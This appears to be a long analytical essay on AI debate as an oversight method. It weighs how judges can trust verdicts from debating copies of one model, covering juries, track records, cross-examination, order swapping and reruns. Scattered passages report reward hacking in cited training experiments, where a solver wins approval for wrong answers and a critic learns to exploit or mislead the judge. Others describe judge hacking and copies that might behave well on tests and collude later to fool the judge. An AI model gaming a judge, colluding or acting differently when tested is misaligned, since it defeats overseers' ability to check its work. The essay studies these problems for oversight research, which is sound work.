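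### Can a copy examine another copy's reasons?

According to Goldman, a second expert can be at least partly independent of the first if she reaches her opinion by a separate route, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs her own experiment. Copies can do this to some extent. If one copy runs a disputed piece of software while another reads its documentation, they have separate evidence despite having the same weights. They would still be likely to misinterpret that evidence in the same ways.

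The other way is for the second expert to examine the first expert's reasons critically. She thinks of objections the first never considered and agrees only after finding that they fail. Her agreement is evidence because she might have found an objection that succeeded.

Whether a copy can catch the model's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose half of the model's errors are slips, such as a dropped minus sign, and the other half are misconceptions that it learned in training. A copy acting as critic catches 80% of the slips and none of the misconceptions, and it never objects to a correct answer. It will then approve 60% of wrong answers (20% of the slips and all the misconceptions). Its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which raises a judge's confidence from 80% to 87%. More copies might catch the remaining slips, but they would all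 miss the misconceptions, so the judge's confidence could never exceed 89%.

Those figures are invented, but Elasky and colleagues' debaters caught some of the mistakes their own copies made. It isn't clear how many of the mistakes they missed were shared misconceptions. A comment under *When does debate help a weak judge* suggests that a critic from the same model family as the judge might miss the same errors, and proposes testing critics from other families.

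Discussion among copies doesn't guarantee good criticism. In another experiment, Laddha and colleagues had three copies of one model judge a solution separately, then criticise and revise the verdicts for up to five rounds. If the copies still disagreed, the majority decided. Together, the copies were less accurate than the model alone. This result may not apply to harder problems, since the models were small and already had the correct answer to compare with. Also, no copy was assigned to find a fault, as a debater is.

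Yang and colleagues also had pairs of models argue over verdicts for up to three rounds. When a weak model argued with a much stronger one from another family, the final decision was 24 to 32 points more accurate than the decision after the first round. For models from the same family, or two strong models, the gain was at most 5 points. This would make sense if discussion helps mainly when one party has information the other lacks, which is never true of two copies with the same information. But the software substituted a default verdict whenever it couldn't read a model's answer, and the researchers didn't record how often, so they treat the result as only suggestive.

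### Several judges for one debate

When a debate has several judges, their errors can also be correlated. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) are concerned about judge hacking, in which debaters learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors. Carro and colleagues describe them as arguing that such errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a jury of diverse judges might reduce the risk.

Even a rare systematic error can be dangerous in a debate. A judge who misjudges one step in 100 would seldom go wrong if the debaters argued about steps chosen at random, but a dishonest debater can try to steer the dispute towards a step he misjudges. Adding judges with the same blind spot wouldn't prevent this. If three judges had independent blind spots, each covering one step in 100, a majority would misjudge only about 3 steps in 10,000. The debater would have far fewer steps to exploit, though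 one that could search through enough arguments might still find one.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate. People share many weaknesses even though they don't have identical weights. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots among the reasons human judgements might mislead an AI system in training.

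Carro and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of jury. With a majority vote of human judges, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are statistically significant, but they include the effect of reading the debate as well as the effect of voting. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so an ordinary vote added only a percentage point or two and a weighted vote about four. Discussing the debate before giving a final verdict did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

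The AI juries are closer to the case of copies. Some consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed five models from three companies. The researchers again assigned each judge a true or a false belief about the general topic, so that one belief or the other had a majority of one. Each judge read the debate and gave a verdict, and the panel then discussed the case for three rounds.

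During the discussion, judges' accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% on seven-member mixed panels and fell from 50.9% to 48.1% on panels of seven copies. The drop could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes is statistically significant. The mixed panels' advantage may not come from using different models, because the researchers also gave the members of those panels different demographic backgrounds to act out.

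Increasing the number of copies from three to seven didn't reliably improve accuracy under any procedure. In a simple vote, for example, panels of three were right 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%. The design almost guaranteed this, because half of the panels had a majority instructed to believe something false. Most judges kept to their instructions, so the vote usually returned whatever the majority had been told. This shows that a vote can preserve a shared error, as Voudouris and colleagues predicted, but it doesn't show how often copies would share an error without such instructions.

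The discussions also show which judges changed their minds. The table gives the share of minority judges who abandoned their answer when the panel didn't have to reach a consensus.

| Panel | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

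On panels of copies, minority judges were more likely to give way to the majority when they were right than when they were wrong, while on panels of mixed models the reverse was true. This difference between the two kinds of panel is statistically significant only for panels of seven. On panels of three copies, correct minorities were slightly more confident than incorrect ones, so a lack of confidence doesn't explain why they gave way. Carro and colleagues suggest that the false positions may have been more persuasive, or that judges instructed to hold false beliefs may have held them more firmly.

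A copy that changes its answer to match the majority, for whatever reason, is one of Goldman's followers. If it is at least as likely to join a wrong majority as a right one, its vote adds no evidence that the majority is right. Forcing panels to agree made this worse. Three-copy panels that had to reach a consensus fell from 49.0% accuracy to 44.0% during the discussion, mostly because panels with a correct majority abandoned the correct answer. A judge who consults several copies should therefore collect their answers before they read one another's.

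### Premises that neither debater disputes

The debaters in an AI debate disagree about the answer but usually agree about much else. For example, two copies arguing over a cracked wall might both assume that the house has the foundations shown on the plans, while one says the clay under them has shrunk and the other says the crack is old and harmless. The judge may be tempted to treat the foundations as settled because even the opponents agree about them.

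When both debaters accept a premise, what the judge can infer depends on whether either had a reason to object. If the premise helps only one side, the other side's silence suggests that the model believes it, much as a concession against interest does. If both cases rely on the premise, neither debater gains by questioning it, so both might accept it even if the model doubts it. The judge can check for such doubts by asking a copy with no assigned side whether the premise is likely to be true.

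But if the model is simply wrong about the foundations, the debate can't expose the error, because the debaters and the extra copy all share it. Such errors can add up over a long argument. Suppose a debate relies on 20 undisputed premises, and the model is wrong about 5% of such premises. If the copies share every error, and the errors are spread at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 is false. Two human experts who were each wrong about 5% of premises, but independently, would both be wrong on only one premise in 400. If each always corrected the other's mistakes, the chance that any of the 20 premises was false would be about 5%. Real experts who learned from the same textbooks would fall somewhere in between.

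A false premise does not always change the answer. The judge can check for himself a few of the premises that neither copy disputes, starting with those that both cases need. For the rest, he would do better to ask an expert, such as a surveyor, or a model with a different training history than to ask another copy of the same model.

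## Track records and credentials

A judge who takes a disputed premise to a surveyor, or to a different AI model, needs a reason to trust that source, and the obvious one is that the source has usually been right before. Goldman suspected that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A track record can't help the judge choose between two copies of one model, because both have the same record, but it can help him decide how much weight to give the outcome of their debate.

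### How a novice can check a record

Goldman argues that a novice can use an astronomer's track record because he can check some of her answers later, such as a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe. If she makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, he can infer that she has some way of predicting them that he lacks, even if he has no idea what it is. Without such checks, he would have to judge her past answers by his own opinions about astronomy, and if those were reliable, he wouldn't need her.

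Cures and repairs can also be evidence of expertise, but Goldman says the novice should see the treated system recover faster than untreated ones do. Most colds clear up within ten days anyway, so a patient's recovery from one is little evidence of his doctor's skill.

A track record also means more when there are more possible answers. Goldman points out that a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and that the engineers who planned the first moon landing could have chosen indefinitely many series of steps, so neither is likely to succeed by guessing. An AI debate usually has two possible answers, and a judge who guesses will be right half the time, so his record must be fairly long before it is good evidence of skill. He would get ten debates in a row right by luck about once in 1,000 attempts.

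AI models can also make claims that a novice can check only later or with help. For example, a novice can't follow a long proof in number theory, but if a model writes the proof in a formal language, he can run a program that checks every step. He still needs someone to confirm that the formal statement matches the model's claim.

### Credentials and test scores

Goldman treats credentials as appraisals by other experts. He assumes that examiners certify a student who has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and who accepts what they regard as the field's basic facts. A degree is therefore partly a sign that the student agrees with her examiners, and it is weak evidence of expertise if the examiners are wrong. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, which casts doubt on its members' expertise despite their many credentials.

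An AI model's credentials are mostly test scores. A score of 90% on a medical examination is also a track record, since it summarises past answers that somebody has marked. Credentials and track records are therefore nearly the same cue for AI models. Unlike in the eclipse example, a novice usually can't mark the answers himself, so he has to trust whoever wrote the answer key, and trust that the model didn't see the questions in training.

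Goldman says novices can use one person's track record as evidence about another person. If an astronomer has proved herself and trains others, her students probably have similar abilities, though some experts are better teachers than others. She can also vouch for people she didn't train. A new version of an AI model is a little like one of her students. The developer may have used similar methods, but the weights have changed, so the old version's record is only indirect evidence about the new one. Two copies of the same model have identical weights, so both debaters share the whole record.

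A judge might still see what looks like a track record, such as a note that Debater 1 has won nine of its last ten debates. If a coin toss assigned the sides each time, those wins can't reflect greater skill. Debater 1 may have drawn the easier side more often by luck, or it may always speak first, to a judge who favours the first speaker. Neither explanation makes the answer it defends today more likely to be true.

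The model's record is more useful for deciding how far to trust claims that both copies accept. The more often the model has been right about similar claims, the fewer of these the judge needs to check against other sources.

### The record of the procedure

A track record can also cover the whole procedure, meaning the debaters, the rules and the judge. Researchers would give the judge debates on questions with known answers, hide those answers from him, and count how often he picked the true side. Goldman discusses only people's track records, so this extends his idea.

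Suppose the judge hears 100 test debates. Answer A is true in 50 and answer B in the other 50, and he is right about 40 of each. He chooses A 80% of the time when A is true and 20% of the time when B is true, so a verdict for A has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the next question resembles the tests and he starts at even odds, he should be 80% confident in his verdict. His track record and verdict together are evidence for the answer he chose, although the record alone favors neither answer.

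The judge can rely on his track record without knowing why his verdicts are usually right. He may have checked a quotation, noticed an unanswered objection or been swayed by jargon, and the record reflects the combined effect of whatever influences him. Someone who never read the debate could rely on the verdict for the same reason.

An overall score can hide a difference in reliability between a judge's approvals and his rejections. Suppose he reviews solutions to programming problems, and approves 48 of 50 correct ones and rejects 32 of 50 faulty ones. He is again right 80 times out of 100. But he approves 96% of correct solutions and 36% of faulty ones, so an approval has a ratio of only 2.7. He rejects 64% of faulty solutions and 4% of correct ones, so a rejection has a ratio of 16. He should keep a separate record for each kind of verdict, and perhaps another for confident verdicts,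 since judges tend to be right more often when they feel sure.

A hundred debates is also a small sample. If a judge gets 80 of them right, his long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, and the ratio anywhere from about 2.5 to 6.5.

### Lucky records

Luck matters more when researchers choose a procedure for its record. Suppose they try 20 versions of a debate, each of which would lead the judge to the right answer 75% of the time, and test each on 100 questions. The best of the 20 will typically score about 83% by chance. Its ratio of right to wrong answers will look like 5 when it is really 3. The researchers can correct this by testing that version again on new questions.

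Luck can do more lasting harm when the people with track records also listen to one another. Huang studied this in *Track Records* with a computer simulation of a scientific community. Each scientist tosses the same coin once per round and tries to work out how often it lands heads. The program scores every scientist's predictions, and everyone can see the scores. The scientists differ in how well they handle evidence, how much they listen to colleagues and how many they consult, but they all consult those with the best records. In a comparison version, they rate one another in the same way but form their opinions only from their own tosses.

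On average over 600 runs, the scientists who took advice were less accurate than those who ignored one another, even though their advisers had the best records. Among those who took advice, being widely sought as an adviser was also a less reliable sign of accuracy. Huang's explanation is that some scientists do well in the first few rounds by luck, and their opinions spread before the records are good evidence of accuracy. Once everyone holds similar opinions, even long records can't separate the scientists. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, for example, a scientist who predicts 72% will have an average squared error only 0.0004 larger than one who predicts 70%.

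Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited 50 rounds before taking advice, and less when half of them chose their advisers at random. Huang compares her results with a more optimistic model by Bruner and Holman, in which scientists gradually learn whom to consult and the reliable ones come to guide the rest. She attributes the difference partly to slower learning in that model, which reduces the influence of early luck.

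The judge of an AI debate is outside such a community, so he can rate the debaters without affecting their opinions. But the models he might consult could be in the same position as Huang's scientists. If developers trained new models on the output of the model that ranked highest on tests, its mistakes could spread to its rivals. The judge would then have little reason to expect an independent second opinion from a rival just because it scored well. Huang's model is very simple, and she offers it as a reason for caution rather than as a description of real science.

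### From questions with known answers to questions without

The ratio of 4 applies only if the next question resembles the test questions. Scoring the verdicts required test questions that somebody could answer independently, but people want AI debate mainly for questions that nobody can answer that way.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) describes a similar problem with a car mechanic. A car owner can tell that his new brake pads work, so he has evidence that the mechanic fits brake pads well, but he has no evidence that the old ones needed replacing. The mechanic could have a perfect record of repairs and still give bad advice about when to repair.

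Researchers can partly check non-experts' judgment by testing them on questions that experts can answer. In sandwiching, an approach that Bowman and colleagues formalised in 2022, non-experts use a model to try to match the performance of experts, and researchers grade their answers against the experts' answers. The debates about short stories have a similar design, because anyone who has read the story can check the judge's verdict.

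These experiments have very different records. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* summarises the first ones with human debaters, in which debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues later let debaters use verified quotations, and their human judges were accurate enough to give a verdict a ratio of about 7. The ratio for Carro and colleagues' human judges was only about 1.4.

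All of these questions had known answers, so a judge with a new question has to decide which experiment it resembles before relying on debate's track record. That depends partly on why he doesn't know the answer. A judge who hasn't read a story can usually understand a passage from it, but a judge who hasn't studied chemistry may not understand the evidence when he sees it. Elasky and colleagues propose using the gap in accuracy between critic and judge to test in advance whether debate will help, but measuring that gap also requires questions with known answers.

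A judge's record can overstate his accuracy on harder questions, even in the same subject. Suppose the model knows the answers to 80 of the 100 test questions, and the judge is right about 70 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, or 80% overall. On harder questions, of which the model knows only half, he would be right about 69% of the time, or 2.2 right verdicts for each wrong one. Testers could anticipate some of this drop by reporting results separately for easy and hard questions. But nobody can measure the judge's accuracy on questions too hard for every expert, so he would have to assume that the trend continued.

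For tasks without checkable answers, researchers might also use a stronger AI model's opinion instead. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers suggest training smaller debaters and a smaller judge, and using the stronger model only to measure the results. This could work if the stronger model makes few mistakes. But if it shares a false belief with the debaters and the judge, it will score the resulting mistakes as successes, and the record will look better than it should.

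For a track record to be useful, the debaters must also behave in real debates as they did in the tests. According to the same post, even in theory debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win, and AIs that are already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge. If a model could recognise test questions, its copies might compete properly in all 100 tests and collude later, and a longer record wouldn't rule this out.

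### How training makes a record out of date

Training can make a good track record worthless, because it changes the debaters but not the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Zachary Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind, measured how a judge's reliability changes during training. One model learned to solve competition mathematics problems, and its reward depended on whether a weaker model judged its final answers correct. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

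In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a critic with the same weights as the solver wrote a short objection before the judge decided. The critic was rewarded more when the judge favoured the solution less. The researchers measured reliability by the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who does no better than chance.

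Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily. The solver learned to get approval for wrong answers, so its rewards kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept most of what it had learned. On problems outside the training set, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A solver trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

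The two-point gain is small, and the researchers consider the judge's steadier reliability more important. In a subject without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there, or notice that the judge's track record no longer applied. A judge who had scored 80% before training might keep quoting that figure while his verdicts became little better than guesses.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its objections grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored longer objections. The researchers had to limit objections to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the experiment. They think debate training probably teaches players to exploit the judge by default, unless the rules restrict them. But word limits may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

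Even with word limits, the critic went from often conceding that a solution was correct early in training to rarely conceding it later. The usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning outweighed that instruction. A judge who had learned in the first week that the critic's objections were usually sound would trust them too much by the last week.

The judge became unreliable sooner when the researchers weakened it by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, the weakened judge's reliability started lower than the standard judge's had with a critic alone, but fell at a similar rate. The solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the standard judge. The researchers suggest that the rate of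 decline may matter more than the starting level. If they are right, testing a judge at the start of training is a poor way to predict how useful it will be at the end.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with easier problems. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with unfounded objections. The DeepMind researchers stress that their own starting model had much room to improve at both solving and criticising, while the Wells team's model had already nearly mastered its problems. This may partly explain the different results, but the experiments also used different models.

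The solver and the verdicts therefore need separate records. The DeepMind team plans to discard the critic after training and use only the solver's first answer, so it cares mainly about whether the solver is right. Someone who reads a debate to settle a question cares whether the verdict is right. Suppose that before training a judge rejected 80% of faulty solutions and 20% of correct ones, so that both approvals and rejections had a ratio of 4. A more aggressive critic then persuades him to reject 95% of faulty solutions and 80% of correct ones. A rejection now has a ratio of only 1.2. An approval still has a ratio of 4, because the judge approves 20% of correct solutions and 5% of faulty ones, but he hardly ever gives one. (These figures are invented.)

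Tricks may also carry over to new questions more easily than skill does. When the researchers trained the models on a fifth of the problems, the gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones widened a lot for the model that learned from correct answers, but only a little for the model that learned from the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. So a judge's record on questions that the debaters never trained on could also become outdated. Each time the model changed, researchers would have to retest the judge against the new debaters on questions with known answers.

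### Does it take an expert to use a record?

Levy doubts that Goldman's criteria can help someone who is at a loss about whom to trust, as Goldman wants, because applying them to a lasting dispute takes expertise that a novice lacks. He agrees that people use the criteria and that these often pick out reliable experts.

Credentials seldom settle such disputes, since both sides have them. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of the people casting doubt on climate science. A non-expert who asks a third expert to assess the first two must then decide which third expert to trust.

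Track records pose a different problem because experts may disagree about what counts as success. Levy's example is whether lockdowns were a good response to COVID-19. They probably prevented many deaths from the disease, but they may have caused others by damaging the economy, and experts still disagree about how recessions affect mortality. One study estimated that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, while other evidence suggests that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. A novice can't score the experts' past predictions if the experts can't agree on what happened. Levy thinks that when a track record is easy to read, people will usually have already used it to settle the dispute.

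Levy compares the novice to a scientist who passes judgement on a field outside her own, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. If an expert is unreliable when she does this, a novice is probably at least as unreliable. Levy concludes that people use the criteria only to extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts a university will trust its graduates. This works well if the university deserves that trust, but even careful checking of credentials can lead people further from the truth if they trust the wrong institutions.

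Goldman gives the best reply in his discussion of track records. The novice can begin with a few experts whose success he has seen for himself, then extend his trust to the people they train or recommend, so that his trust rests on something he has checked. Levy could answer that such records rarely bear on the disputes people care about, and he seems to be right about disputes like the one over lockdowns.

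The judge of an AI debate is better placed because he doesn't have to rely on whatever records a public controversy has left behind. Levy says that to compare mechanics properly, someone would have to assign a wide sample of drivers to them at random, which is beyond most people. Researchers can do the equivalent with debates by assigning the sides at random, running as many copies as their budget allows and choosing questions whose answers nobody disputes. The judge can take part himself and count his correct verdicts afterwards, which requires no knowledge of the subject. Levy wants institutions to make the signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability, and a published record that researchers retested after every round of training would be such a sign.

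Levy's objection is much stronger against the next step, deciding whether a new question resembles the tests. Suppose the debate is about whether a new drug is safe. To tell whether his record on short stories applies, the judge would have to know how drug trials go wrong and whether a debater could show him such a flaw in a short quotation. If he asks a pharmacologist, he is extending his trust in the way Levy describes.

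He can at least allow for his uncertainty. If he thinks there is an even chance that his 80% record applies to the drug question, and that otherwise his verdict is no better than a coin toss, he should expect to be right 65% of the time. This lowers the ratio for his verdict from 4 to about 1.9.

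## Separating, swapping and rerunning copies

A new copy of an AI model works only from its weights and the text the judge gives it. The judge can therefore question a copy without giving it the latest part of the debate, swap the debaters' places, or start the whole debate again. Goldman's list doesn't include tests like these, since nobody could run them on two human experts. A judge who consults a pharmacologist, for example, can't make her forget the conversation and answer again.

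### Shifting meanings

Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10. (There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7.) She says that three of them lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If Bob objects that 7 is the only prime between 5 and 10, Alice replies that her range includes 5. If he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she replies that her second range starts after 5. A judge who looks only at the step in dispute may find either reply reasonable and not notice that her argument works only if the second range both includes and excludes 5.

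Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe in *Writeup* how this problem spoiled debates they ran between people at OpenAI. The questions were physics puzzles, and each debater had 250 characters for an argument. One debater argued that when air escapes from a bubble in a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over the side of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water spills only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases. The debater could switch between these two meanings of "displacement" depending on which step the opponent attacked, and an honest opponent couldn't reliably explain the switch in so little space.

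Barnes and colleagues' solution is cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent:

1. When Alice makes a statement, the software saves a copy of her as she is at that moment. For a language model, this can mean saving the text it has seen and written so far.
2. Bob asks the copy a question of up to 200 characters, such as whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.
3. The copy answers, also in up to 200 characters, without knowing what has happened in the debate since.
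4. Bob can ask about ten times, and the copies that answer can't communicate. He then chooses which answer to quote to the judge.

If the copies all say that the range includes 5, Bob attacks the double counting. If they all say that it doesn't, he attacks the claim that the range contains two primes. If they disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction.

Cross-examination can also work after Bob has attacked. Suppose he has disputed the second count, and Alice has replied that her range includes 5. A copy that doesn't know about the attack must guess which meaning she will need. If it guesses at random, it contradicts her half the time. The probability that at least one of k independent copies contradicts her is

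1 − 1/2^k

If the copies guess independently, Bob's chance of catching Alice is 87.5% with three copies and 99.9% with ten. But copies of one model may not guess independently. If they all pick the meaning that includes 5, Bob could question a hundred of them without catching Alice. Bob does better to question the copies first and use their answer to choose his attack.

An honest debater's copies may also contradict it by accident. If each copy misunderstands the question 5% of the time, at least one of ten answers will be wrong about 40% of the time, and Bob could quote that one. The judge would learn more from seeing all ten answers. One odd answer is probably a slip, whereas an even split suggests the debater never had a fixed meaning.

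### Witnesses who can't confer

People have long questioned suspects and witnesses separately for a similar reason. In the Book of Susanna, two elders claim to have seen a married woman with a lover under a tree. Daniel separates them and asks each what kind of tree it was. One says a mastic tree and the other an oak, which exposes the lie.

Complexity theorists study a formal version of this method. Suppose two provers tell a verifier that a huge map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. The verifier picks two neighbours at random. He asks the first prover for the colour of one of them, and the second prover for the colour of either the same country or its neighbour. Their answers must match if he asked both about the same country, and differ if he asked about neighbours. The provers can agree on a plan beforehand, but they can't communicate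 once the questions begin. If no valid colouring exists, every plan fails for some pair of questions, and the verifier will almost certainly find a failure if he repeats the test often enough.

In 1991, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a polynomial-time verifier can use two separated provers to check the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class of problems whose proposed solutions may be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, the class that ordinary debate can reach, and theorists believe that it is larger. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends debate to NEXP as well. If Alice claims to have a solution too long for the judge to read, Bob can question her copies about single pieces of it, so she has to answer as if she had fixed every piece in advance.

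This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that it therefore doesn't show whether real models could use the method efficiently, or whether a dishonest debater would gain an advantage if both had limited resources. Bob also can't ask about a flaw that he doesn't know how to find, so cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, as *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) acknowledged later in 2020.

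### Copies that invent the same falsehood

The elders gave different answers because each had to make up a tree. Two copies of a model might both say "oak" without communicating, because they have the same weights and so the same idea of what a likely tree would be. Suppose that truthful witnesses agree on such a detail 95% of the time. If two human liars would agree by chance 10% of the time, agreement is 9.5 times as likely from truthful witnesses as from liars. If two lying copies would agree 80% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.2. (These figures are invented.)

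Copies that lie about the map gain nothing from being similar. The proof already allows the provers to plan their answers together, and the verifier catches them because every plan has a flaw. Alice's argument about primes fails for a similar reason, since each meaning of "between" makes one of her steps wrong. But many false claims are internally consistent. If a drug trial had 40 patients but the model has learned that it had 400, every copy may answer 400, and further questions may reveal no contradiction.

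Withholding the later part of the debate from a copy stops it from fitting its answer to that part. It doesn't remove a false belief the model learned in training, or a plan Alice had written down before the software saved the copy. It also doesn't stop copies from independently inventing the same lie. Because the saved copy has the same weights as Bob, it may even predict his next attack and choose the meaning Alice will need. Bob can make this harder by choosing his attack at random.

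The resemblance can help Bob too. In arguing for cross-examination, Barnes and colleagues assume that, because the debaters are copies, Bob knows how Alice's copies will answer and can plan his questions accordingly. This may be too optimistic, because two copies with the same weights can still work out different things, especially if each spends its time on its own side of the case.

Cross-examination may also make training unstable. A debater does better when its own copies give the same answer, but worse when its opponent, which is also a copy, can predict that answer. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and can't plan in secret. Partners lose if they play different moves. If the model always plays rock, its opponents can play paper. If it plays at random, partners choose different moves two-thirds of the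 time. Barnes and colleagues think that cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning that under any pair of strategies, at least one debater would gain by changing its own.

There is little evidence that cross-examination works. Barnes and colleagues say it seemed to help in practice, but they give no accuracy figures. Their debaters were people, so they had to approximate the copying. One method is to return to an earlier round when an answer surprises the opponent, fix the answer there, and replay the debate. Another, which they hadn't tested, gives each debater a partner who leaves the room and later answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. No published experiment seems to have measured whether cross-examination makes people or AI models better judges of debates between copies. UK AISI lists it among several versions of debate that are all still insufficient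 in some way.

### Swapping places

Researchers have much more experience with swapping, which they use to deal with a judge's preference for a particular position in the transcript. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, AI judges often favoured either the first or the second answer, more so in debate than in other procedures. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that the second debater had a significant advantage when the debaters took turns.

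Researchers can measure judges' preference for the side that appears first by showing them each debate in both orders. Suppose the true side wins 70% of debates when it appears first and 50% when it appears second. Judges are then right 60% of the time on average, and appearing first raises the true side's win rate 10 percentage points above that average.

Researchers can't separate a judge's preference for one speaking order from differences between the questions unless they run each debate in both orders. Liu and colleagues used only one order for each detective story, so a better result when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first might only mean that those stories were easier.

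Swapping is simplest when the debaters write at the same time. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 write each round's arguments simultaneously, then swapped the order of the arguments within each round, which turned 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates. If the debaters take turns, swapping would put replies before the points they answer. Researchers can instead generate a new debate with the speakers in the opposite order, but a different verdict could then reflect any mix of the judge's preference for one position in the order, a real benefit of speaking last, and chance differences between the arguments.

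For a single question, a common rule is to have the judge read both versions, accept the verdict if it is the same each time, and otherwise record a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for AI judges and puts their position bias at up to 10 to 15 points. With the figures above, and if the two readings are independent, both favour the true side 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5) and both favour the false side 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5). A consistent verdict is therefore right 70% of the time, but half the debates end in a tie. Two copies of an AI judge can each read one version without knowing the other's verdict. A person would remember the first reading, so the test needs two people, who may differ in other ways.

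Some AI judges prefer one position so strongly that they would produce many ties. *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order of the summaries in each pair and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position both times for 794 pairs and the first position both times for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second both times for 68 pairs and the first both times for 38.

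A model's preference for the first or second position can also change with the task. When GPT-4o-mini was shown pairs of summaries in both orders, it chose whichever came second for 273 pairs and whichever came first for 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), the same model usually preferred the response shown first on 21 of 29 questions. A correction based on summaries could therefore make the model's verdicts on debates worse. Researchers would need to measure the preference on debates like the ones they want the model to judge.

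Researchers can swap labels in the same way, in case the judge prefers "Debater A" to "Debater B". They can also swap the debaters' sides. With two human experts, this would help separate the strength of each side from the skill of its defender, if the experts could argue the second debate as though the first had never happened. Two copies of a model are equally skilled, so swapping their sides matters only if something else differs between them, such as their instructions or access to a search engine.

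Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders made the results less variable but didn't change the average position that judges chose. They concluded that choosing the order at random is enough. This is reasonable for an experiment with hundreds of debates, where the judges' preference for one position helps the true side about as often as it hurts it. But a judge settling one question gets only one random order, which may favour the wrong side.

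Swapping the two sides' places also can't remove a judge's preference for something in the arguments themselves. If the judge likes jargon and the side defending the false answer uses more of it, that side keeps its advantage after the swap.

### Running the debate again

A second debate between the same copies may produce different arguments and a different verdict. The judge could run the debate 11 times and go by the majority verdict, but this helps only if the errors differ between runs.

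Suppose the true side has a 60% chance of winning each run, whatever the question, and the runs are independent. The majority of 11 runs is then right about 75% of the time. Suppose instead that the judge is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the others, perhaps because he has a false belief that no argument in these debates can shift. A single run and the majority of 11 are then both right 60% of the time, because every run on the same question gives the same verdict.

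In a third case, the true side wins 90% of runs on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. This also averages 60%, but repetition makes the judge less accurate:

| Number of runs | 60% chance on every question | Always right on 60% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 90% chance on half of the questions, 30% on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 60% | 59% |
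| 11 | 75% | 60% | 54% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% | 50% |

On the harder half of the questions, a single run sometimes reaches the right answer by luck. Repeating the run removes these lucky verdicts as well as those that were wrong by chance.

How much a unanimous result should convince the judge depends on whether the runs are independent. Suppose he starts at even odds and the true side has a 60% chance of winning each run. If the runs are independent, 11 wins out of 11 for one answer make it about 86 times as likely to be right as wrong (60/40, or 1.5, to the 11th power). If his verdict never changes between runs, 11 wins are no more evidence than one, and the answer is only 1.5 times as likely to be right as wrong. Unanimity itself suggests the second case, because 11 independent runs would all agree less than once in 200 attempts.

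The little evidence available suggests that repeating a debate would leave much of the error in place. Yang and colleagues found that extra votes from one model barely improved its accuracy, although their judges compared finished responses and didn't read debates. Researchers could measure how much repetition helps by running many debates on each question in a set with known answers. A majority vote is worth the extra runs if the true side wins about 60% of runs on every question, but it adds little if that side wins nearly all the runs on some questions and almost none on others.

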